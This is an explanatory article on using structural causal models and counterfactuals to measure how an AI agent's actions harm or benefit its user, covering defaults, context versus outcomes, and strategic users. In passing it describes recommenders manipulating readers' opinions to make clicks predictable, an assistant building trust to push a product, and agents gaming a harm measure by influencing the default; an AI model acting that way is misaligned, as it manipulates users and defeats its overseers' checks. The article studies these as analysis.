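# Causal models of how an AI agent's actions affect its user

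## Background: causal models and counterfactual questions

The effect of an AI agent on its user is the difference between what happened to the user and what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. For example, a reader's opinions may shift after a recommender system picks posts for them, or a person may repeat an answer that an assistant gave them. We can't determine the agent's effect from these outcomes alone, because the reader's opinions might have shifted anyway and the person might have reached the same answer unaided. A claim about the agent's effect must therefore specify which alternative behavior is being used for comparison.

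Causal models let us state that question exactly and compute an answer under assumptions that the modeller has to spell out. Statisticians and economists built them to study subjects such as medicines and job-training programmes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) applied them to agents and users in *Counterfactual harm*. They wanted to determine whether an agent's action harmed someone and by how much, how much harm to expect from an action before the agent takes it, and which actions balance harm and benefit well. In their set-up, the "user" is the person whom the agent's actions make better or worse off. The agent may be trying to help her, or may pursue some other objective without any information about what she wants.

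### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) represents a system as a set of variables, with one equation for each variable it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how much it cooks. Each equation runs from causes to effect, so turning the knob affects how much the meat cooks, but removing the meat doesn't affect the knob.

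In the general form that Richens and colleagues use, an SCM has four parts:

- observable variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which the model represents explicitly;
- noise terms E₁, …, Eₙ, one for each observable variable, with a probability distribution P(E);
- a graph, with an arrow into each variable from its noise term and from each of its direct causes (its "parents"), and no route along the arrows from a variable back to itself;
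- functions that compute each variable from its parents and its noise term, xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, eᵢ).

A noise term represents everything about the user or the world that affects a variable but isn't in the model. The graph contains less information than the functions. For example, it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that their values are multiplied.

The functions are deterministic, so all the chance in the model sits in the noise terms. Once they have values, every other variable follows by working through the equations in order. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of the noise values that produce it:

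P(Y = y) = Σ P(e), summed over every e for which Y(e) = y.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the noise terms often represent the individuals under study, such as patients, students or customers. One setting of the noise terms is then one person in one situation, and P(E) describes how common such people and situations are. "The same user" in an imagined alternative means the same noise values.

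### Interventions and potential outcomes

The modeller changes the equations to find out what an action would do. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x. Every other function stays the same, as does the distribution of the noise. (A soft intervention uses another rule instead of a constant.) Suppose the knob on the grill is at high and someone overrides the burner to set the flame to low. The meat comes out rare instead of well done, but the gas level in the model stays high because the intervention affects only variables downstream of the flame.

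*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the same operation to a content recommender. The posts it shows affect a reader's opinion, and the posts and the opinion both affect the reader's clicks. Intervening on the posts cuts their link to whatever usually determines the recommender's choice. The altered model then gives the opinion this reader would hold after seeing the posts set by the intervention.

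That opinion is a potential outcome, which is the value an outcome would take for the same user, with the same noise terms, under a stated action. It is usually written Yₐ(e), where Y is the outcome, a is the action and e is the values of the noise terms. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, stress that Y₀ and Y₁ are distinct variables, not two readings of one. Every person has both, but the data contain only the one that matches the action taken. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers commonly get around it by averaging. If they assign the action at random, the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀, even though nobody has observed that difference in any single person.

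### A constructed example: the assistant and the yes/no question

The example below is hypothetical, and its numbers are not measurements of any real assistant. Its structure and numbers come from a medical example in which Richens and colleagues compare no treatment with two drugs.

A user has to answer a yes/no question. The agent's action A takes one of three values. Either the assistant stays out of it and she answers alone (A = 0), or it shows her evidence (A = 1), or it gives her a verdict (A = 2). The outcome Y is 1 if her answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three independent noise terms settle the matter:

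- E₁ = 1 if she would be right alone, with probability 0.5;
- E₂ = 1 if evidence does not move her, with probability 0.4;
- E₃ = 1 if the verdict is wrong, with probability 0.2.

Alone, she is right when E₁ = 1. With evidence, she is right if she would have been right alone (E₁ = 1) or if the evidence moves her (E₂ = 0). With a verdict, she follows it, so she is right when E₃ = 0. Each of the eight possible combinations of the three noise terms determines all three potential outcomes.

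| E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | Probability | Alone (Y₀) | Evidence (Y₁) | Verdict (Y₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | right | right | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | right | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | right | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | wrong | right | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | wrong | wrong | right |
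| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Adding up the rows gives the success rates. Alone, she is right 50% of the time. With evidence, she is wrong only when she would have been wrong alone and the evidence does not change her answer. This has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so she is right 80% of the time. With a verdict, she is wrong when the verdict is wrong, which also has probability 0.2, so she is again right 80% of the time. A trial that recorded only right and wrong answers would rank the two kinds of help equally. But they fail for different users, and measures of harm reflect this difference.

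The model assumes that evidence never misleads a user who would have been right alone, but real evidence can be selective or confusing. It also assumes that nobody overrules a verdict. Perhaps its strongest assumption is that the user and the assistant make errors independently, since a question that is hard for the user may well be hard for the assistant too.

### Three kinds of question

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, which they name the Pearl Causal Hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. First-level questions are about associations, such as whether users who read a verdict are right more often than users who don't. Second-level questions are about the effects of an action, such as how often users would be right if the assistant gave everyone a verdict. Third-level questions are about what would have happened to a particular person if something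 had been different, such as whether a user who read a verdict and got the answer wrong would have been right without it.

The answers to these questions can differ widely. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and hurts everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients show. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks good. But if everyone were made to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it. The drug looked good because doctors gave it mostly to the patients it helped. Records of who used an AI assistant and how they fared can lead to the same mistake, because people who turn to an assistant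 may differ from those who do not.

The second and third levels are harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues borrow a case in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads wins as much on average as calling tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

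We can answer questions of the second kind with experiments, but in general not questions of the third. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers at the level above. A counterfactual question depends on how one person's potential outcomes under different actions are related. Wang and colleagues explain that even a randomised trial does not reveal this, because it shows each person under only one action.

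### Computing a counterfactual

With a fully specified SCM in hand, there is a set procedure for the third kind of question. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats it as the very definition of a counterfactual in such a model. It has three steps:

1. Abduction. Use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the noise terms.
2. Action. Replace the function for the action with the alternative action, by a hard intervention.
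3. Prediction. Run the altered model with the updated noise terms and read off the outcome.

For the user who saw evidence and still answered wrongly, abduction gives E₁ = 0 and E₂ = 1, the only noise values consistent with that outcome. Setting A = 0 then yields a wrong answer, so she would certainly have been wrong alone. For the user who followed a verdict to a wrong answer, abduction gives E₃ = 1 but no information about E₁, which keeps its original probability of 0.5. She would therefore have been right alone with probability 0.5.

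A success can also be informative. If a user saw evidence and answered correctly, the probability that she would have been right alone rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Her two noise terms are also no longer independent, because if she would have been wrong alone, the evidence must have changed her answer. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes abduction as the most computationally demanding of the three steps, because it requires running the model backwards from outcomes to noise. The updated noise terms usually have a more complicated distribution than the original ones, as they do here.

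Each step also corresponds to a level of the hierarchy, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains. Without the action step, the procedure answers a question about association, and without abduction it answers an interventional question about users in general. A counterfactual question about a particular user whose outcome is already known requires both steps.

This result depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose the assistant's verdicts are still wrong 20% of the time, but only on questions that the user would also have got wrong by herself. The success rates are still 50% without the assistant and 80% with it, so a trial comparing those rates could not distinguish this model from the original. Yet a user who followed a wrong verdict would certainly have been wrong on her own in this model, whereas in the original she had an even chance of being right.

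The standard procedure holds the noise terms fixed across the actual and imagined cases and explains the difference between them by a change in the equations. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts this with reasoning that keeps the equations and lets the background conditions differ. The standard procedure seems right for judging an agent, because we want to vary the agent's action while keeping the user as she was.

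### Where the approach comes from

The mathematics of causal models has several sources. The biologist Sewall Wright worked on causal models in the 1920s. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. Economists, beginning with Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, proposed representing an intervention by altering an equation, which Strotz and Wold called "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl combined these equations with graphs in a 1995 paper and a 2000 book. Pearl has said that the key was a slide in a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes, which showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

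In philosophy, David Lewis's 1973 theory explains causal claims through conditionals of the form "if the first event had not occurred, the second would not have occurred". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) places this theory at the start of the modern debate. Lewis evaluates these conditionals by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. In a structural causal model (SCM), the equations and the intervention determine the answer, so no judgement of similarity is needed.

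The idea that harm is counterfactual owes much to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who was trying to make precise John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others. In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, Feinberg (1986) tests for harm by asking whether the victim is worse off than he otherwise would have been. In one of his cases, a boy falling from a cliff to certain death touches a wire that an electric company has negligently left live, which kills him at once. Feinberg holds that the company harmed the boy, but that the harm is much less grave because he was worse off for only perhaps a second.

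In *Harm*, Rabenberg distinguishes this counterfactual view from a historical one, on which harm means being worse off than before. Suppose a student's writing improves over a year with an assistant but would have improved more without it. She is harmed on the counterfactual view but not on the historical one.

Philosophers now call the general view the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account in Lewis's terms, comparing how well off the person actually is with how well off she is in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. Richens and colleagues compute this comparison with an SCM, and they let the person asking choose which default action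 counts as not performing the original one.

The account is the most widely accepted one, but it has many critics. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* addresses the objection, among others, that the account blurs the line between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals implies that the value of any event for a person ranges indeterminately from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Wingårdh (2026) goes further in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, arguing that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off.

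Using an SCM does not refute this, because the model only assumes that each user has definite noise values. Those values determine her answer under every action, so the only uncertainty left is ours about which values she has. No experiment on real people can directly check whether they have such values.

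## Sorting the variables into action, context and outcome

An intervention on the agent's action can only change variables that lie downstream of it. Richens and colleagues build this into their set-up. They take the simplest case, in which one agent acts once, and divide all the variables into three groups:

- the action A, which the agent chooses;
- the outcomes Y, which are the variables downstream of the action;
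- the context X, which is everything else.

In the medical example, the context covers anything that might influence the choice of treatment or the patient's recovery, such as her medical history. In the yes/no example, it might include how hard the question is and how much the user already knows. The user's answer is an outcome. So are her confidence in it and her opinion of the assistant afterwards, if the model includes them.

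Sorting the variables requires knowing what the conversation influenced as well as the order of events. A news report that the user reads after talking to an assistant is part of the context if the conversation didn't influence what the report said or whether she read it. But if a researcher asks her after the conversation what she used to believe, her reply is an outcome, because the conversation may have changed how she remembers it.

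Richens and colleagues represent the user's preferences with a utility function, U(a, x, y), which gives a number to every combination of action, context and outcome. Since the action is one of the inputs, two actions can differ in utility even when they lead to the same outcome. For example, a user may prefer to work out an answer from evidence even if a verdict would have been just as accurate. After action a in context x, her expected utility is

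E[U | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) U(a, x, y), summed over the possible outcomes y.

The agent may be maximising something other than what the user cares about. Suppose a recommender maximises clicks, and a reader clicks on a misleading post with probability 0.6 and on an accurate one with probability 0.4. The recommender will show her the misleading post. If she cares only about being well informed, the effect on her depends on how each post changes her chance of being well informed, not on the click rates.

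### Why the context stays the same

The context variables have the same values in the actual world and the imagined one, because their functions don't take the action or anything downstream of it as an input, and the noise terms are the same in both worlds. Richens and colleagues write this as X_ā = X, where ā is the default action that they use for comparison. They compare the user's utility in the actual world, U(a, x, y), with her utility in the imagined one, U(ā, x, y\*), where y\* is the imagined outcome. Since x is the same in both, the difference can't come from the user having had a different education or a harder question.

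Something outside the model might still affect both the agent's choice and the outcome. Richens and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the noise terms are independent of one another, so that there are no hidden common causes. It follows that

P(y | a, x) = P(Yₐ = y | x).

The left side is how often outcome y occurs among users in context x for whom the agent chose action a. The right side is how often y would occur if the agent chose a for everyone in that context. Without the assumption, the two sides can be very different.

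Suppose that half of the assistant's users sound unsure of themselves. They would be right 20% of the time if they answered alone, and the other users 80%, which averages to the same 50% as before. With a verdict from the assistant, users in both halves are right 80% of the time. The assistant gives a verdict to 90% of the unsure users and 10% of the others. The users who answer alone are then mostly confident ones, and as a group they are right 74% of the time. Comparing them with the users who got a verdict suggests that verdicts raise accuracy by 6 percentage points, when the true average effect is 30.

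The modeller can correct this by adding "sounds unsure" to the context. Verdicts raise accuracy by 60 points among users who sound unsure and make no difference among the others. This correction only works if the modeller knows what the assistant was responding to, an assumption that Richens and colleagues acknowledge may limit where their measure applies.

### The user before and after the action

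Some variables describing the user are context and others are outcomes. In the content recommender that Everitt and colleagues describe, the reader's original opinion and her influenced opinion are separate variables. The original opinion is context, because she held it before the recommender chose any posts, and the influenced opinion is an outcome.

The reader's opinion needs separate variables for before and after she sees the posts. With a single variable, the arrows would form a loop, because the recommender uses information about her opinion to choose posts, which then affect her opinion. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies the same restriction to a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat to become fitter. The system can use the person's step count but not their resulting fitness, because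 the recommendation would then depend on its own effect.

In a conversation, the outcomes of each reply become part of the context for the next. For example, the user's trust after the assistant's third reply is an outcome of that reply and part of the context for the fourth. Whether a variable counts as context therefore depends on which action we are asking about. If we want the effect of the whole conversation, we have to treat all the assistant's replies together as the action. Then only variables that the replies couldn't influence are context, and the user's trust after each reply is an outcome.

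### What happens if trust goes in the wrong group

The following example uses invented numbers. An assistant either opens a conversation with advice on a trivial matter (A = 1) or doesn't (A = 0). In either case, it later recommends a product. The opening advice raises the probability that the user has high trust in the assistant from 0.2 to 0.8. Users with high trust follow the recommendation with probability 0.9, and those with low trust with probability 0.1. The opening advice affects the user's decision only by changing their trust.

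The probability that a user follows the recommendation is then:

- with the opening advice, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74;
- without it, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The total effect is 0.48. Suppose an analyst treats trust as context, perhaps because it looks like a fact about the user, and compares only users with the same level of trust. With or without the opening advice, 90% of high-trust users and 10% of low-trust users follow the recommendation. The effect seems to be zero in both groups, so the analyst concludes that the opening advice had no influence.

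A full SCM can also identify the users who account for the 0.48. Suppose that 10% of users would follow the recommendation regardless of trust, 10% would ignore it regardless, and 80% would follow it only if their trust were high. Suppose also that the opening advice never lowers anyone's trust, so that 60% of users have high trust only because of it. If these two traits are independent, 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of users follow the recommendation because of the opening advice, and the analyst's method misses all of them.

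Holding trust fixed can show how much of the effect bypasses it. Suppose we leave out the opening advice but give each user the level of trust she would have had with it. The probability of following the recommendation is then 0.74, so the entire effect passes through trust. Everitt and colleagues combine two scenarios in the same way for their recommender, asking how often a reader would click on the usual post if she held the opinion she would have had after seeing a different one. These are path-specific effects, which measure the agent's influence along particular paths rather than its overall effect on the user.

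The opposite mistake is to let the context vary. Suppose now that half of users arrive with high trust, and that nothing the assistant does at the start changes anyone's trust. The opening advice then has no effect on anyone. But if the analyst draws a new level of trust for each user when constructing the imagined world, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of users will seem to have followed the recommendation because of the advice, and another 20% will seem to have ignored it because of the advice. The average effect is still correct, at zero, but the claims about individual users are wrong, and so is any measure of harm that relies on them.

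### Causal influence diagrams

Causal influence diagrams sort the same variables for a different purpose, to predict what an agent will do if it is trained to maximise a given objective. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what it maximises, and structure nodes (called "chance nodes" in the 2019 paper) represent everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before choosing. A decision node has no function determining its value until someone specifies a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on those observations. The model then becomes an ordinary SCM.

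In the recommender example, the reader's original opinion determines the contents of a model of her opinions, which the recommender uses to choose posts. The posts and her original opinion affect her influenced opinion. The posts and her influenced opinion then affect her clicks. The two ways of sorting these variables compare as follows.

| Variable | Type of node | Place in the partition |
|---|---|---|
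| Original opinion | structure | context |
| Model of the reader's opinions | structure | context |
| Posts | decision | action |
| Influenced opinion | structure | outcome |
| Clicks | utility | outcome |

Structure nodes can be either context or outcomes, so a node's type isn't enough to classify it. The modeller finds the outcomes by starting at the posts and following the arrows forward.

"Utility" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. In the diagram it means clicks, which the recommender maximises, while Richens and colleagues use it to mean the user's utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional reader's clicks may be easier to predict (they call this an instrumental control incentive on her opinion). If the modeller used clicks as the reader's utility, these posts would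 count as benefits to her. A model of the effect on the reader therefore needs a separate variable for her utility.

Diagrams also record what the agent can observe, which the partition leaves out. In the calorie example, the user's physical activity and her step count are both context, but the system observes only the step count. It therefore can't distinguish a sedentary user from an active one who forgot to wear her tracker, and it will recommend the same diet to both.

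Sorting the variables into action, context and outcome takes less causal knowledge than drawing a full diagram. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that produce the same probabilities under every policy, although a variable affects the utility in only one of them. Suppose that variable is the reader's opinion and the utility is her clicks. We couldn't tell from any record of posts, opinions and clicks whether her opinion affected her clicks. But her opinion is downstream of the posts in both diagrams, so it is an outcome either way, and the total effect of the posts is the same.

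The modeller still has to know which variables the action influences. Everitt and colleagues note that many of the arrows follow from how developers design the agent and its objective. This seems right for the arrows into the decision, since developers usually know what data a recommender receives. Knowing the design helps much less with the arrows from the posts to the reader's opinion, which depend on how people respond to what they read.

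### Users who respond to the policy

So far, the user has responded only to what the agent does to her. But she may also know how the agent generally behaves and change her behaviour in advance. A reader who knows that a recommender tracks her clicks may avoid clicking on gossip so that the recommender doesn't show her more of it. The recommender's policy then influences her click history, even though that history comes before each recommendation and looks like context.

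*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) models several decision-makers who each choose a policy, and distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A pre-policy intervention happens before the policies are chosen, so the others can adapt to it, whereas a post-policy intervention happens after everyone has chosen, so nobody can. Standard causal models don't make this distinction because they contain no decision-makers who could adapt.

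One example, from the economist Michael Spence, involves a worker and a firm with an automated hiring system. The worker is either hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. The only information the system has about her is whether she went. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a version in which a job offer is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers her payoff by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy.

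Suppose the system hires only graduates. Both types of worker will go to university, since this leaves the hard-working one with 4 and the lazy one with 3, rather than 0. Now suppose the firm changes the system to hire everyone. If the firm keeps the change secret, workers still go to university and get the job, so the change doesn't affect them. If the firm announces the change before they decide, they skip university and end up with 5. The hard-working worker gains 1 and the lazy one gains 2.

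The worker's education is context for a single hiring decision, but an outcome of an announced change in hiring policy. Hammond and colleagues show this by giving every variable an extra node for the rule or probabilities that govern it. In the result, which they call a mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the firm's hiring rule to the worker's rule for choosing whether to study, and another runs from her rule to her education. If we treat the policy as the action and follow the arrows from it, we again sort the variables correctly.

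Whether others know about a change can reverse its effect. Mishra and colleagues describe a game between a leader and a follower, in which the leader does better with option T than with option B whatever the follower does. Without a commitment, the leader plays T and gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower changes its reply and the leader gets 3. But if the leader secretly switches to B, the follower doesn't adapt and the leader gets less than 2.

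Mishra and colleagues also allow each decision-maker to know about some changes and not others. This is probably closer to how companies deploy AI products, since a company may announce one change to an assistant and make another without telling anyone. They first work out the policies of the decision-makers who won't learn of any further changes, and hold those policies fixed. They then apply the next change and repeat the process for everyone else.

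To do all this, the modeller needs a theory of how users choose their policies. Modellers usually assume that everyone responds in the best way to everyone else, which gives a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which nobody can gain by deviating alone. A game can have several equilibria, so the answer to a causal question may hold in only some of them. Hammond and colleagues can also represent people who settle for a good enough policy, but the modeller must still specify what counts as good enough. It's reasonable to ignore these complications when modelling a single reply to a user who has already asked her question. They matter more when a company is deciding how an assistant should behave for the next year, because users will have time to learn what it does.

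### Repeated decisions

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these models to agents that act repeatedly. It starts with a model of one period in which some variables, called "root" variables, have neither a function nor a probability distribution and get their values from outside the model. The modeller then specifies which variable at the end of one period supplies the value of each root variable in the next, and how much to discount later utility. For an assistant, a period could be one turn of a conversation, and the user's trust at the end of one turn would become her trust at the start of the next.

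The difficult part is deciding which variables to carry forward. Benthall and Lujan illustrate this with a consumer who lives for two periods. In the basic version, her first-period spending affects the second period only through her savings, so savings are the only choice-dependent variable the model has to carry forward. They then add habits, so that the more she spent in the first period, the less she enjoys any given level of spending in the second. The model must then carry forward her first-period spending as well as her savings.

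An assistant can affect its user through more than one causal path. If a user gets used to receiving verdicts, she may become worse at weighing evidence herself. A model that carried forward only the text of the conversation would omit this change, and someone using that model would attribute her later mistakes to the difficulty of the questions.

The agent's memory can be another of these variables. Benthall and Lujan do not assume, as standard models of agents with incomplete information usually do, that the agent combines everything it has observed into the best possible estimate of its situation. In one of their examples, the agent has no memory unless the modeller adds a variable for it, and in another it has to give up some utility to remember accurately. An assistant's notes about a user would fit this scheme as an outcome of one session and part of the context for the next. But the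 framework covers only one decision-maker so far. It can include a user whose responses follow fixed equations, but not one who learns the assistant's policy and chooses her own in response.

Richens and colleagues outline a version of their harm measure for repeated decisions, which shows why the choice of period matters. At each step, they compare the user's immediate reward with the one she would have received if the agent had taken the default action in the same situation. In the earlier example of the assistant whose opening advice raises trust, suppose that a user who follows the product recommendation loses 1 unit, and that the default is to recommend the product without the opening advice. At the first step, the user gains and loses nothing under either action, so the harm is zero. At the second step, the assistant does what it would have done by default, so the harm is zero again.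 Yet over the whole conversation, the opening advice causes an extra 48 users in every 100 to lose a unit.

The step-by-step measure misses this loss because it treats trust as context at the second step, even though the assistant raised it at the first. The modeller can avoid the problem by treating both replies as a single action, which makes trust an outcome again. The modeller can also reduce the first step's reward by the loss that higher trust is expected to cause later, but this requires knowing in advance what the assistant will recommend.

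## Describing the agent's behaviour as a departure from a default policy

To describe how an agent affected its user, we compare a model in which the agent follows its actual policy with an otherwise identical model in which it follows a default policy. The hardest part is choosing the default, because the same reply to the same user can count as harmful, harmless or helpful depending on which default we compare it with.

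### Inserting a policy into the model

Everitt and colleagues define a policy π for a decision node as a function of what the agent observes and the decision's own noise term, which allows the agent to act at random. Inserting π into the model M gives an ordinary SCM, which they write as M_π.

Suppose an assistant can observe whether a user sounds unsure of herself, and can either stay out of it (A = 0) or give a verdict (A = 2). Here are three of its possible policies:

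- stay out of it for everyone: A := 0;
- give everyone a verdict: A := 2;
- give a verdict to users who sound unsure and leave the others alone: A := 2 if unsure, otherwise 0.

Switching from one policy to another is a soft intervention on A, since under the new policy A may still depend on what the agent observes. The first two policies set A to a constant, so switching to either of them is also a hard intervention.

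If π is the actual policy and π̄ the default, the effect on a user with noise terms e is

Y_π(e) − Y_π̄(e).

Averaging over P(e) gives the average effect. Both models have the same noise terms, so the outcome can differ only for users whom the two policies treat differently.

We can see this with the earlier users, half of whom sound unsure. Without a verdict, the unsure users are right 20% of the time and the confident ones 80%. The assistant's verdicts are right 80% of the time for both groups. The default policy is to give no verdicts. Giving everyone a verdict raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, and so does giving verdicts only to the unsure users, but the two policies affect different people. If the assistant's errors are independent of the users', giving everyone a verdict leads 10% of all users to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. This 10% is made up of confident users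 (8% of all users) and unsure users (2%). Giving verdicts only to the unsure users misleads just the 2%.

### Choosing a default means choosing a question

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the harm an action causes depends on what would have happened if the agent had not performed it. Richens and colleagues think it more natural to compare the action with a specific default than with doing nothing, which the account's wording seems to suggest. For example, we would measure the harm a medicine causes by comparing it with a placebo, and the harm from a negligent medical decision by comparing it with standard clinical practice.

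An assistant has several plausible defaults, and each goes with a different question.

| Default | Question |
|---|---|
| No action | What did this reply do, compared with sending nothing? |
| The user alone | What did having the assistant do, compared with not having it? |
| Standard practice | Did the user do worse than she would have with competent help? |
| The previous system | What did the update change? |
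| A random policy | What did the assistant's way of choosing replies do, beyond the effect of getting some reply? |

The first two are easy to confuse. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on AI systems that change the world as little as possible, distinguishes a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on from one in which the agent outputs something that amounts to doing nothing, such as an empty string. A user who gets an empty reply has still spent time typing her question and may wait for an answer, whereas without the assistant she might have asked a friend. Even "alone" needs to be defined, because she may have a search engine or a rival assistant.

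Doing nothing can also be a bad default. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing at any point, the car crashes. A penalty that uses this default compares spilling coffee in the car with a crash, so it won't discourage the agent from spilling the coffee. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

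A random policy can separate the effect of what the agent selects from the effect of exposure to anything at all. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a recommender that picks topics uniformly at random for this purpose when they study users' preferences. In general, though, they favour setting the default state by simulating what would happen to the user under a policy that the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate that, they can use a rule for how the user's state tends to change by itself. Failing that, they can hold the state at its current value, which works if it would have changed little anyway. Whichever method they choose, the default state must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. Otherwise an agent trained on the comparison could improve its score by influencing the default state.

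The figures can differ a lot and still all be correct. The assistant in the earlier example gives everyone a verdict and is right 80% of the time. Compared with the user alone, it raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. If standard practice is to show evidence, which also leads to 80% right answers, the effect is zero. If the previous version of the assistant gave verdicts that were right 70% of the time, the update added 10 points. If the default is a random policy that picks equally often among doing nothing, showing evidence and giving a verdict, users are right 70% of the time under it, so the effect is also 10 points.

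### The golf clubs and the omission problem

Defaults also bear on the omission problem, a standard objection to the counterfactual comparative account. In one example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happy. He would have been better off with them, so the account seems to imply that she harmed him. Intuitively, though, she only failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues model the case with two variables. Alice's action A is 1 if she gives Bob the clubs and 0 if she doesn't, and the outcome Y is 1 if he has clubs and 0 if he doesn't, with Y := A. Alice has no obligation to give him anything, so they take A = 0 as the default. She doesn't give him the clubs, so her action matches the default and the harm is zero whatever Bob's preferences are.

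Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The default is then to hand them over, so A = 1. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, Alice harms him by 1 when she doesn't hand them over. Her action, the outcome and the equation relating them are the same as before, but the default is different because Alice now owes Bob the clubs.

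This solves the omission problem in the sense that the measure gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but the modeller had to decide beforehand what Alice owed Bob and express that in the default. What an AI assistant owes its user is often less clear. Suppose someone asks an assistant to format a list of her medicines, and it does so without mentioning that two of them are dangerous together. The silence causes no harm if the default is only to format the list, but it may cause a great deal if the default is what a pharmacist would do on seeing the list.

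Richens and colleagues work through further variants using the medical example on which the yes/no example is based. The probabilities are the same. Half of patients recover untreated, treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The patient dies in each of the four cases below. The last column gives the probability that she would have survived under the default, which here equals the harm if survival is worth 1 and death 0.

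| What happened | Default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| She received treatment 1 | no treatment | 0 |
| Her doctor failed to treat her, though guidelines required treatment 1 | treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| Her doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2, and she had an allergic reaction | no treatment | 0.5 |
| A bystander with no duty of care did not treat her | no treatment | 0 |

The bystander and the doctor who failed to treat her did the same thing, with the same result. The doctor's harm is 0.6 because treatment 1 would have cured her with that probability, whereas the bystander's harm is zero because not treating her was the default. Richens and colleagues add that the bystander may still deserve moral criticism for failing to benefit her.

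The allergic reaction is harder to classify. Treatment 2 was standard practice, so the harm would be zero if standard practice were the default. Richens and colleagues choose "no treatment" because they take the question to be what the drug did to the patient, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do. Someone investigating the doctor's conduct could reasonably choose standard practice. In Richens and colleagues' fifth variant, untreated patients in a trial get additional care, so the comparison also depends on whether we count the effect of that care.

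### Who chooses the default?

Richens and colleagues require anyone asking about harm to supply a causal model, a utility function, a default and, if desired, a set of causal paths to consider. They don't offer a general method for finding the right default. They point out that a claim about how well a treatment works also needs a baseline, and that nobody expects the definition of a treatment effect to supply one. People can ask "Was the treatment effective?" without naming a baseline because the context usually makes clear whether the comparison is with a placebo or another drug. Some philosophers have objected to comparative accounts of harm because it isn't always clear which comparison to make. Richens and colleagues reply that this ambiguity lies in our everyday statements about harm, and that having to state the comparison removes it.

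This leaves the practical worry that whoever chooses the default can decide the verdict. The table below shows how far this can go in the yes/no example. Each entry is the proportion of users who get a wrong answer under the actual policy but would have been right under the default.

| Default | Actual: alone | Actual: evidence | Actual: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Evidence | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
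| Verdict | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

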